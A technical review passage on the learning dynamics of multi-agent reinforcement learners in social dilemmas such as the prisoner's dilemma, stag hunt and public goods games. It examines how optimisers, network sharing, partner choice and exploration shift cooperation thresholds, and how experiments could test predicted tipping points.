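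A target network is a copy of the learner's network that stays fixed between updates and supplies the estimate of future reward (the term γ max Q). In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), deep Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma refresh this copy every 16 rounds. They also discard their stored rounds after each update to avoid learning from outdated data.

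This delay may make learning more stable. In a game without states, a frozen target adds the same constant to every action's payoff, so between refreshes the agents learn as if γ were zero. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Goll and colleagues' fixed point is stable at γ = 0 for all the temperatures considered earlier. If the agents settle before each refresh, each refresh shifts the target less than the last, and the oscillations at high γ disappear. At T = 1 and α = 0.01, settling takes roughly 2,000 rounds, so refreshing the target every 16 rounds would probably do little to stabilize learning. Varying the refresh interval at γ = 0.8 would be a simple way to test this.

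### Adaptive optimisers

Most deep learners don't use a fixed learning rate. The most common optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so steps don't shrink in proportion with the gradients. It also uses momentum, so each step follows an average of recent gradients.

This can change which basin the agents start in. In the stag hunt with a temptation of 2.5, if one policy-gradient agent starts at 90% cooperation, the other has to start above 26% for both to end up cooperating. An idealised Adam without momentum ignores the size of the gradient, so both agents' preferences move at the same speed and the threshold rises to 31%. A pair that starts at 90% and 30% would end in cooperation under the ordinary policy gradient but in defection under this optimiser.

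The optimiser also affects stability. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derive equations for two opponents that both use Adam. Near an equilibrium the gradients vanish, so Adam divides by a small constant s that prevents division by zero. The effective learning rate is then α/s. With α = 0.001 and s = 0.0001, for example, it is 10. Let μ be the momentum, and suppose that the ordinary gradient equation has an eigenvalue −p + qi with q larger than p. Feng and colleagues' formula then implies that the equilibrium is stable only if

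α/s < 2p (1 − μ) / [(q² − p²)(1 + μ)]

For the eigenvalue −0.1 + i, the step-size limit is about 0.2 without momentum and 0.01 with μ = 0.9. Momentum therefore makes it harder for the opponents to settle. It usually helps a network that minimises a fixed error, because progress there comes from repeated steps in the same direction, which momentum adds up. Opponents whose strategies cycle need to keep changing direction, and momentum delays those changes. The proofs also show that Adam diverges in games with purely bilinear payoffs (linear in each agent's strategy), whatever its settings.

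Feng and colleagues' experiments with competing networks that generate and judge images fit these predictions, but all their results concern zero-sum games. Sampling noise also keeps the gradients from vanishing, which lowers the effective learning rate. In social dilemmas, momentum should most affect the thresholds at which agents begin to oscillate. It shouldn't move a saddle-node bifurcation, such as the disappearance of the cooperative equilibrium in the stag hunt, because an eigenvalue of zero in the ordinary equation stays zero under Adam.

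### Hidden states and shared networks

An agent that sees only part of the state may be unable to punish defection. In Geng and colleagues' reputation model, cooperation with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 requires a discount factor γ above 0.2 if partners notice every bad reputation. The threshold rises to 0.4 if they notice only half, and no γ is high enough if they notice fewer than one in five. In Ku and colleagues' simulations, agents couldn't see their own last action, so they couldn't play Pavlov at any γ.

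A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one round to the next, could restore the missing information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such networks when each agent observes only part of its environment. The threshold then depends on both the game and what information the network learns to retain.

Many systems also train several agents with one network. If the agents always act on identical information, their policies are identical and can't diverge. This removes the oscillations of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma at high γ, but in the snowdrift game it keeps two agents in the swings and chaos that separate learners would escape by specialising. Sharing a network also makes Pavlov easier to reach, as in Bertrand and colleagues' self-play. If the network takes each agent's identity as an input, the agents' policies can differ, but one agent's experience still changes the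 others' behaviour. The appropriate equation is then somewhere between those for self-play and independent learning.

### Measuring the dynamics of trained networks

Instead of simplifying deep learners until an equation fits them, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the training algorithm itself as the dynamical system. Each update takes the agents' current parameters and recent experience, adds noise, and produces new parameters. Nobody can solve this system on paper, so the researchers run it and measure four things:

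- how widely the parameters spread once early training is over
- the largest Lyapunov exponent
- the dimension of the attractor, which is near 0 for a fixed point and near 1 for a cycle
- how often, and in what pattern, the system returns to earlier states

They trained deep Q-learners on a prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, a stag hunt, chicken (a form of snowdrift) and Simple Spread, in which three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding. They used eight random seeds for each game.

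The results only partly matched the theory. With Boltzmann exploration, agents in the prisoner's dilemma mostly ended near mutual defection, as the replicator dynamics predict, but from some starting points they ended elsewhere. In matching pennies the cycles grew wider, and in chicken the agents drifted towards defection. With ε-greedy exploration, the prisoner's dilemma had two resting points instead of one. This resembles the two attractors that ε-greedy agents can have without a network, but the paper doesn't test whether the cause is the same.

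The measurements are also harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The paper classifies the prisoner's dilemma as a fixed point. By its own criteria, a stable fixed point should have a negative Lyapunov exponent, but the exponent for the prisoner's dilemma is about zero. The game's attractor dimension (0.438) is also almost identical to that of Simple Spread (0.441), which the paper classifies as a noisy cycle. Matching pennies has a positive exponent of 0.039, which should indicate chaos, but the paper treats it as a cycle.

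Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied γ and the final exploration rate in matching pennies. Raising γ towards 1 suppressed the cycles, and reducing the final exploration rate to zero made the agents settle. Goll and colleagues found the opposite effect of γ for Boltzmann learners in the prisoner's dilemma, so forecasters can't assume that a higher γ always destabilises learning.

The method shows what kind of behaviour a trained system has reached but doesn't predict where that behaviour will change. The paper compares its results with replicator dynamics only by eye. Its stag hunt would have allowed a sharper test. The game gives a reward of 4 if both agents hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 if they differ, and the standard Boltzmann equation predicts that two agents who hunt hare will switch to stag once the temperature passes about 1.15. Training deep Q-learners on both sides of that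 value would show how far a network moves the threshold.

### When agents can change partners

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) extends the equations to games in which agents can change partners. Its agents have no neural network and learn by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses sampled rewards. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Each agent plays a fixed number of rounds per episode. Under the "out-for-tat" rule, an agent keeps its partner after a round only if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

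For episodes of two rounds, an agent's probability of cooperating, x, changes on average at the rate

dx/dt = 2α x² (1 − x)² (b × variance − 2c)

where the variance is that of x across the population. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds. Its only benefit is that an agent who cooperates in the first round can keep a partner who also cooperated, and such partners are more cooperative than average. The expected improvement in the next partner's cooperation is exactly the variance. If all agents cooperate equally often, a new partner is as good as the old one, and cooperating brings no advantage.

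This means average cooperation rises if the variance exceeds a threshold of 2c/b. As the agents become more cooperative, they also become more alike, and the rise stops when the variance falls to 2c/b. Since probabilities between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, cooperation can rise only if b is more than eight times c. (The paper gives the condition as b > 4c, which is necessary but not sufficient.) Longer episodes make cooperation more rewarding. Under the mean equation, everyone ends up defecting if partners are rematched at random or always stay together.

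However, the mean equation fails in the paper's main experiment. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the variance must exceed 0.067 for cooperation to grow, but it starts at only 0.05. The equation therefore predicts that cooperation will decline, and the variance shrinks further as it does. Yet in the simulations, part of the population becomes highly cooperative.

Russell and colleagues also derive an equation that includes the noise from sampled actions and partners. It closely matches simulations averaged over 30 runs of 1,000 agents each, for all four partner-choice rules they tested. Noise spreads out the agents' policies, which presumably pushes the variance past the threshold.

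In the mean equation, the learning rate α sets only the speed, but with noise it also affects the outcome. When all agents start at 50% cooperation, a cooperative group forms only if α is high enough. The noise equation is least accurate at such learning rates, where a forecaster would most need it. By contrast, Bouteiller and colleagues found that the learning rate changed only the speed in simulations with 200,000 policy-gradient agents, but those agents use exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. A forecast for a deep policy-gradient system should therefore include the noise of its updates.

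### Wide networks and large populations

In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant throughout training, which makes the learning equation solvable. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) uses this to derive an exact formula for the scores in deep Q-learning that accounts for changing batches of replayed data and frozen targets. The paper tests the formula on a grid where a single agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The training error jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell close to zero. But the test used the formula in place of a network, so it shows that the formula can learn, but not that a network of ordinary size would follow it.

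The theory covers one agent in an environment without randomness. A partner that explores makes rewards random, and a partner that learns changes them over time, so neither fits the assumptions. No known kernel theory gives a threshold for cooperation in games with partly conflicting interests. Related work, such as *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) and *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025), concerns min-max and zero-sum games.

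Theories of large populations come closer to forecasting the tip into defection, but they don't model deep networks. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) gives an equation for Boltzmann Q-learners that share a resource. The equation's predictions closely match the simulations. The agents' initial Q-values and the initial state of the resource determine whether the agents preserve or exhaust it.

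*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies gradient learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learns one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another for after its partner defects. The difference between them, r, measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. If an agent cooperates more often, a partner with reciprocity r returns r times as much extra cooperation. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff against that partner only if r exceeds cost/benefit.

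Whether a population passes this threshold can depend on how much its learning rates vary. In simulations with 2,500 agents where cooperation cost half the benefit it gave, agents that all learned at a rate of 0.2 ended in mutual defection. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, they ended up cooperating almost all the time. All populations first became unforgiving, but slow learners kept their high reciprocity through this phase, which later made cooperation worthwhile for the rest. A small amount of noise in the updates had a similar effect in a population with equal learning rates, but not in an isolated pair.

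Wolfe and Plotkin also repeated the experiment with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The boundary between defection and cooperation became sharper as the population grew, which a strict phase transition requires. They prove conditions under which an unforgiving population is certain to end in defection, and matching conditions for cooperation. Neither of their main populations met either set of conditions when it first became unforgiving, so the position of the boundary still has to be found by simulation.

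## Tipping points measured in deep multi-agent systems

Since 2017, researchers have trained deep learners in many social dilemmas and recorded how cooperation changes with the settings. These experiments can show whether abrupt changes occur, but they provide little evidence about whether the equations of learning dynamics can forecast them, because the researchers rarely had a calculated threshold to compare with their results.

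### Early experiments

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents, each with its own deep Q-network, in two grid-world games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the victim from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. Neither game has an action called "defect", so the paper measured how often agents fired the beam or hunted alone.

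Agents with a higher discount factor γ defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam earns nothing at first and helps the agent only once the rival is gone. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high γ didn't learn to defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the delayed consequence of defecting is a loss, so a high γ favours cooperation instead by helping to stabilise Pavlov.

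A larger replay buffer reduced defection in both games. A larger network increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The equations in earlier sections can't produce the network-size effect because they treat cooperation and defection as actions the agents already know how to perform.

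The researchers also estimated payoff tables by letting trained cooperative and aggressive policies play each other. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. A forecaster could put such a table into the equations for two-action games, but the table would leave out how hard each policy is to learn.

Bertrand and colleagues came closer to testing a theory. They had proved that table-based learners in self-play can move from always defect to Pavlov, and they checked whether a deep Q-network does the same. The network played against a random opponent for about 500 iterations and then against itself. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations, as the theory suggests, but it first learned to cooperate after being exploited, which neither Pavlov nor the table-based learners do. It unlearned this only at the end. This may have happened because the network uses the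 same weights for every situation, so learning in one situation can change its behavior in others.

This experiment can't locate a threshold because the researchers didn't vary any parameter. With their payoffs, Pavlov is stable when γ is above about 0.13, and they trained at a much higher value (0.6 according to the text, 0.8 according to the list of settings). Repeating the runs with γ above and below 0.13 would test that threshold directly.

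### Exploration in a shared network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents that share one deep Q-network. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours on a grid and observes its own and their actions from the previous round. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by 1 + c. Weng and Lee varied the training temperatures and varied c from 0.10 to 0.40. After training, they measured cooperation with learning switched off and the temperature fixed at 0.10.

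Cooperation fell as either the cost or the amount of exploration rose. Weng and Lee call this a collapse, but also describe the transition as "continuous, not abrupt". Their threshold is the highest cost at which average cooperation stays above 55%. Any smooth decline would cross such a line, so the threshold doesn't show that a small change in cost abruptly changes cooperation. The curves for 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents also nearly coincide, which supports their claim that the decline doesn't depend on population size but is evidence against a phase transition in the strict sense.

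It is also unclear whether strong exploration turns the agents into defectors. As exploration increases, the average gap between the two actions' scores shrinks towards zero. With a gap of 0.02 and a temperature of 0.10, an agent takes the lower-rated action 45% of the time. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect agents being nearly indifferent between the two actions.

No equation predicted these results. For agents without memory, the standard Boltzmann equation gives a cooperation rate of

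1 / (1 + exp(c/T))

which rises with exploration, the opposite of what Weng and Lee found. The cooperation at low exploration must come from something that this equation omits, such as the agents' memory of the previous round. For two agents with one round of memory that rarely explore, Pavlov is stable in this game if γ exceeds c. Weng and Lee set γ to 0.99, which satisfies the condition at every cost they tested. With γ between 0.10 and 0.40, the predicted boundary would have fallen inside their map, although a proper forecast would have to account for four neighbours.

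Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, partly because the decline looks different when ten groups of agents each have their own network. But those groups cooperate much less to begin with, so the researchers had to lower the cut-off from 55% to 15%. A change to the network's inputs gives stronger evidence about the cause. When the network also received the current temperature and the progress of training, cooperation no longer fell with exploration, which suggests that the decline was not a property of the game alone.

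(The abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation. According to the results, agents with four randomly chosen neighbours behaved almost like those on the grid, and only a "small-world" network, which has some long-range connections, kept cooperation low throughout.)

### A switch that follows from the payoffs

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report a much sharper change in a public goods game with 40,000 agents on a grid. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, and a cooperator contributes 1 to the pool of each of its groups. A multiplier enlarges each pool, and the group's members share it equally. The researchers raised the multiplier in steps of 0.1.

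They compared two standard policy-gradient methods: PPO, which limits the size of each update, and MAPPO, which adds a critic that sees every agent's action. Under both, the agents defected when the multiplier was below 5 and cooperated above 5. The dilemma itself ends at 5, because a contribution of 1 returns one fifth of the multiplier to the contributor. Above 5, contributing increases an agent's own payoff whatever the others do.

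A third method also rewards each agent with 0.75 for every cooperator in its own group, including itself. Across an agent's five groups, cooperating lowers its game payoff by 5 minus the multiplier but adds 0.75 in reward, so agents should switch to cooperation at a multiplier of 4.25. The paper doesn't calculate this threshold. In the experiment, every run ended in defection at 4.3 and in cooperation at 4.4. At 4.3, cooperating yields only 0.05 more than defecting, so 1,000 training iterations may have been too few. Longer runs could show whether that explains the gap.

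The results at a multiplier of exactly 5 show how to tell a switch in incentives from a tipping point with two attractors. Under MAPPO, average cooperation was 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points between runs. If each run had ended in either full cooperation or full defection, the standard deviation would have been about 49 points. Instead, the runs gathered around the middle, as expected if agents earn the same whether they cooperate or defect. With the third method, agents ended up defecting at a multiplier of 4.1 and cooperating at 4.7, whether all or only half of them began as defectors.

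Yang and colleagues also varied exploration by changing how strongly MAPPO rewards even policies. More exploration increased cooperation below 5 and slowed the approach to full cooperation above 5. They describe the increase as an escape from a basin of defection. A simpler explanation is that exploration pushes every policy towards an even mix of actions. It does the same in the Boltzmann equation, which has only one attractor when an action's advantage is fixed.

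The learning rule still affects how often agents cooperate. In the same game, table-based Q-learners never cooperated more than 60% of the time, even at a multiplier of 6, where contributing always yields the higher payoff.

### Phases in a coordination task

Yamaguchi's experiment, in which agents try to reach a shared goal on a grid, is one of the larger ones, but it gives weak evidence of a tipping point between its coordinated, fragile and jammed regimes. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and agent density, with sides of 8 to 32 cells and agents filling about 3% to 50% of the cells, and left out the combination that needed the most computation. Agents succeeded less often on larger grids as well as on more crowded ones.

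No agent in the experiment gains by exploiting the others, so the experiment doesn't concern cooperation and defection. The agents share one deep Q-network and one replay buffer, so they aren't independent learners, although the paper calls them that. Only an identifier in the network's input distinguishes one agent from another.

Yamaguchi's method of drawing boundaries would produce three regimes even from a smooth decline. Yamaguchi measures how often all agents reach the goal and how stable their learning is, then maps how far each condition lies from the point where both measures are at their 60th percentile. This distance is small in the middle of a decline and large at both ends, so a contour line appears on each side of the middle. The paper's "double Instability Ridge" consists of two such lines.

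The measure of success also exaggerates the effect of group size. If every agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, two agents would both succeed in 98% of episodes, but 288 agents, the largest group in the study, would all succeed in only 6%. Training episodes also end once the total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. Two or four agents can reach this total only if all of them arrive, but a large group can reach it while some agents are still on their way. If Yamaguchi used the same rule in evaluation, large groups could fail by this measure however well they had learned.

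The replay buffer, which always holds 100,000 steps, is another hidden variable. That is at least 780 episodes for two agents on the smallest grid, but about one and a half full-length episodes for 256 agents on the largest. The conditions therefore differ in the age of the training data as well as in size and density.

When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, the three regimes disappeared and the agents didn't coordinate at any density. This test covered only the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds (repeat runs that differ only by chance). Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the instability, because identical agents face identical environments. But updating a shared policy changes every agent's environment, even if the agents are identical. The test does show that the regimes depend on how the network is built, so the boundaries may not apply to a system with different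 inputs.

### Separate networks and language models

The agents in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* are closer to the independent learners in the theory. Each of the 32 agents has its own deep Q-network and plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. The researchers varied the probability that any two agents are connected. Most runs with a probability above 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent, ended in complete mutual defection. The researchers found this threshold empirically and had no equation for it. The connections also differed from run to run, so the results don't show whether differences in outcome came from chance in training or from the shape of the network.

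Two other experiments from 2026 change how agents are trained, but neither locates a threshold. *Coopshift* (2026) measures cooperation at seven stages of a language model's post-training. Between two of these stages, cooperation after a long history of play rose by about 15 percentage points, and the drop in cooperation across the tested range of payoffs shrank from about 13 points to less than one. A model that responds so little to payoffs has no payoff threshold in that range. The stages are also different training procedures, so an experimenter can't vary them in small steps.

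In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they trained with a mixed pool of partners, including simple fixed strategies. They ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner. Varying the share of fixed strategies between these two conditions could reveal a threshold.

The table sums up the experiments that come closest to measuring one.

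| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Runs | What changed | Threshold predicted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | γ, buffer size, network size, and the game's rewards or supply of apples | Number not stated | Defection rose or fell | No |
| Bertrand and colleagues (deep Q-network) | Nothing | 5 | Agents reached Pavlov | No, though theory suggested the outcome |
| Weng and Lee | Temperature and cost of cooperating | 30 per combination | Cooperation declined gradually | No |
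| Yang and colleagues | Multiplier | 50 per value | Full defection gave way to full cooperation | The payoffs imply 5 and, with the extra reward, 4.25 |
| Yamaguchi | Grid size and density | 50 per condition | Success declined | No |
| *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* | Connections between agents | 100 random networks of each type | Mutual defection rose | No |

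### How to test a predicted threshold

An experimenter should write the forecast down before training any agents, including how much error would still count as a success. The forecast has to specify the whole system. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas depend jointly on the algorithm, the agents' memory and γ. The reward scale matters too. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma without changing their order. Agents that had learned to cooperate by rewarding each other under the original payoffs largely failed to do so under the new ones.

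The next step is to check for hysteresis by raising the parameter slowly during a run, letting the agents settle at each value, then lowering it again. Training new agents at each value can reveal hysteresis only if some start out cooperating and others defecting. None of the experiments in the table included a two-way sweep of a training parameter.

Averaging across runs can hide a tipping point. If half the runs end at 98% cooperation and half at 2%, the average is 50%, the same as if every run had ended at 50%. Experimenters therefore have to plot every run and use enough seeds to observe the rarer outcome. If 10% of runs end in that outcome, the chance of never observing it is 59% with five seeds, 12% with 20, and 0.5% with 50.

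Runs near the threshold should last much longer than seems necessary. If the measured threshold keeps moving as the runs get longer, the experimenter has measured how long the agents take to leave a state, not the parameter value at which that state disappears.

Slow recovery can be an early sign that the agents are nearing a threshold. In the stag hunt with a payoff of 1.5 for mutual defection, the predicted collapse is at T ≈ 0.363. The table shows how long the agents take to recover after a small disturbance makes both cooperate less. It assumes α = 0.01, γ = 0 and agents that update both scores every time.

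| Temperature | Cooperation | Updates until the disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 170 |
| 0.34 | 90% | 280 |
| 0.35 | 88% | 380 |
| 0.36 | 85% | 820 |

Random fluctuations last longer for the same reason. If the noise stays the same, the variance of the average gap between the scores should increase about fivefold between T = 0.30 and T = 0.36. The experimenter has to disturb both agents in the same direction, because a disturbance that pushes them apart fades within about 50 updates even at T = 0.36.

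These warning signs aren't reliable for every system. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the variation between runs peaked at a multiplier of 5, although the agents there were merely indifferent. ε-greedy agents may give no such warning, because their policies don't respond to small changes in the scores and recovery therefore doesn't slow down as the cooperative state approaches its end. Wolfe and Plotkin found that cooperation in a large population could recover from a disturbance when agents had different learning rates, and proved that it couldn't when all the rates were equal.

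Finally, the experimenter can repeat the test with more agents to see whether the change sharpens. The measure has to be an average per agent, because a measure that requires every agent to succeed falls as the group grows, whether or not the change sharpens.

### Testing the stag hunt forecast

The stag hunt is a good first case because the forecast is precise and the game takes little compute to simulate. The agents should use Boltzmann choice with γ = 0 and start by cooperating at T = 0.20. The experimenter raises the temperature to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, allowing 10,000 updates at each step, and then lowers it again. Thirty seeds would probably be enough for a first test, and a tipping temperature between 0.35 and 0.38 could count as a success.

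A rough estimate suggests that noise alone would end cooperation after tens of thousands of rounds when T = 0.35, α = 0.01 and each update uses one round. Averaging about 1,000 rounds in each update largely removes this problem.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Cooperation drops from about 85% to 2% close to T = 0.363 and doesn't return on the way down | The forecast is confirmed |
| The drop comes earlier, but moves towards 0.363 with larger batches or a smaller α | Sampling noise ended cooperation early |
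| The drop comes later, but moves towards 0.363 with longer runs | The runs were too short |
| The drop stays at a clearly different temperature, and cooperation doesn't return | The predicted value is wrong, but the predicted type of change may be right |
| Every run declines gradually, or cooperation returns at the same temperature | The forecast is refuted |

One successful forecast could be a coincidence, so the experimenter should test related forecasts without adjusting anything else. Raising the payoff for mutual defection to 2 should move the collapse to T ≈ 0.321, and doubling all the original payoffs should move it to about 0.726. A run with γ = 0.8, in which agents update only the action they have just taken, would help decide between the standard equation for Q-learning (threshold 0.363) and the corrected one (about 0.24).

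The tests should begin with table-based learners, because a failure there would point to a mistake in the equation or the program. The experimenter can then switch to a deep Q-network and add a replay buffer, an adaptive optimiser and other features one at a time. With γ = 0, most of these features shouldn't shift the threshold, because they affect how the scores change over time but not the values at which the scores are correct. The features could still make cooperation unstable at a lower temperature.

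The loss function is an important exception. Bertrand and colleagues, Weng and Lee, and Yamaguchi all train their deep Q-networks with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. In the stag hunt, a cooperator usually earns 3 but occasionally earns 0. If the limit is 1, a common default, the network gives too little weight to the zeros and overestimates the value of cooperation. Solving for the fixed points with this loss gives a cooperation rate of 86% at T = 0.5, and the cooperative equilibrium doesn't disappear at any temperature. An experimenter who used the Huber loss on individual payoffs would see no collapse and might wrongly blame the theory. Using the squared error avoids this problem, and so does dividing both the payoffs and the temperatures by ten, which keeps every error below the limit.
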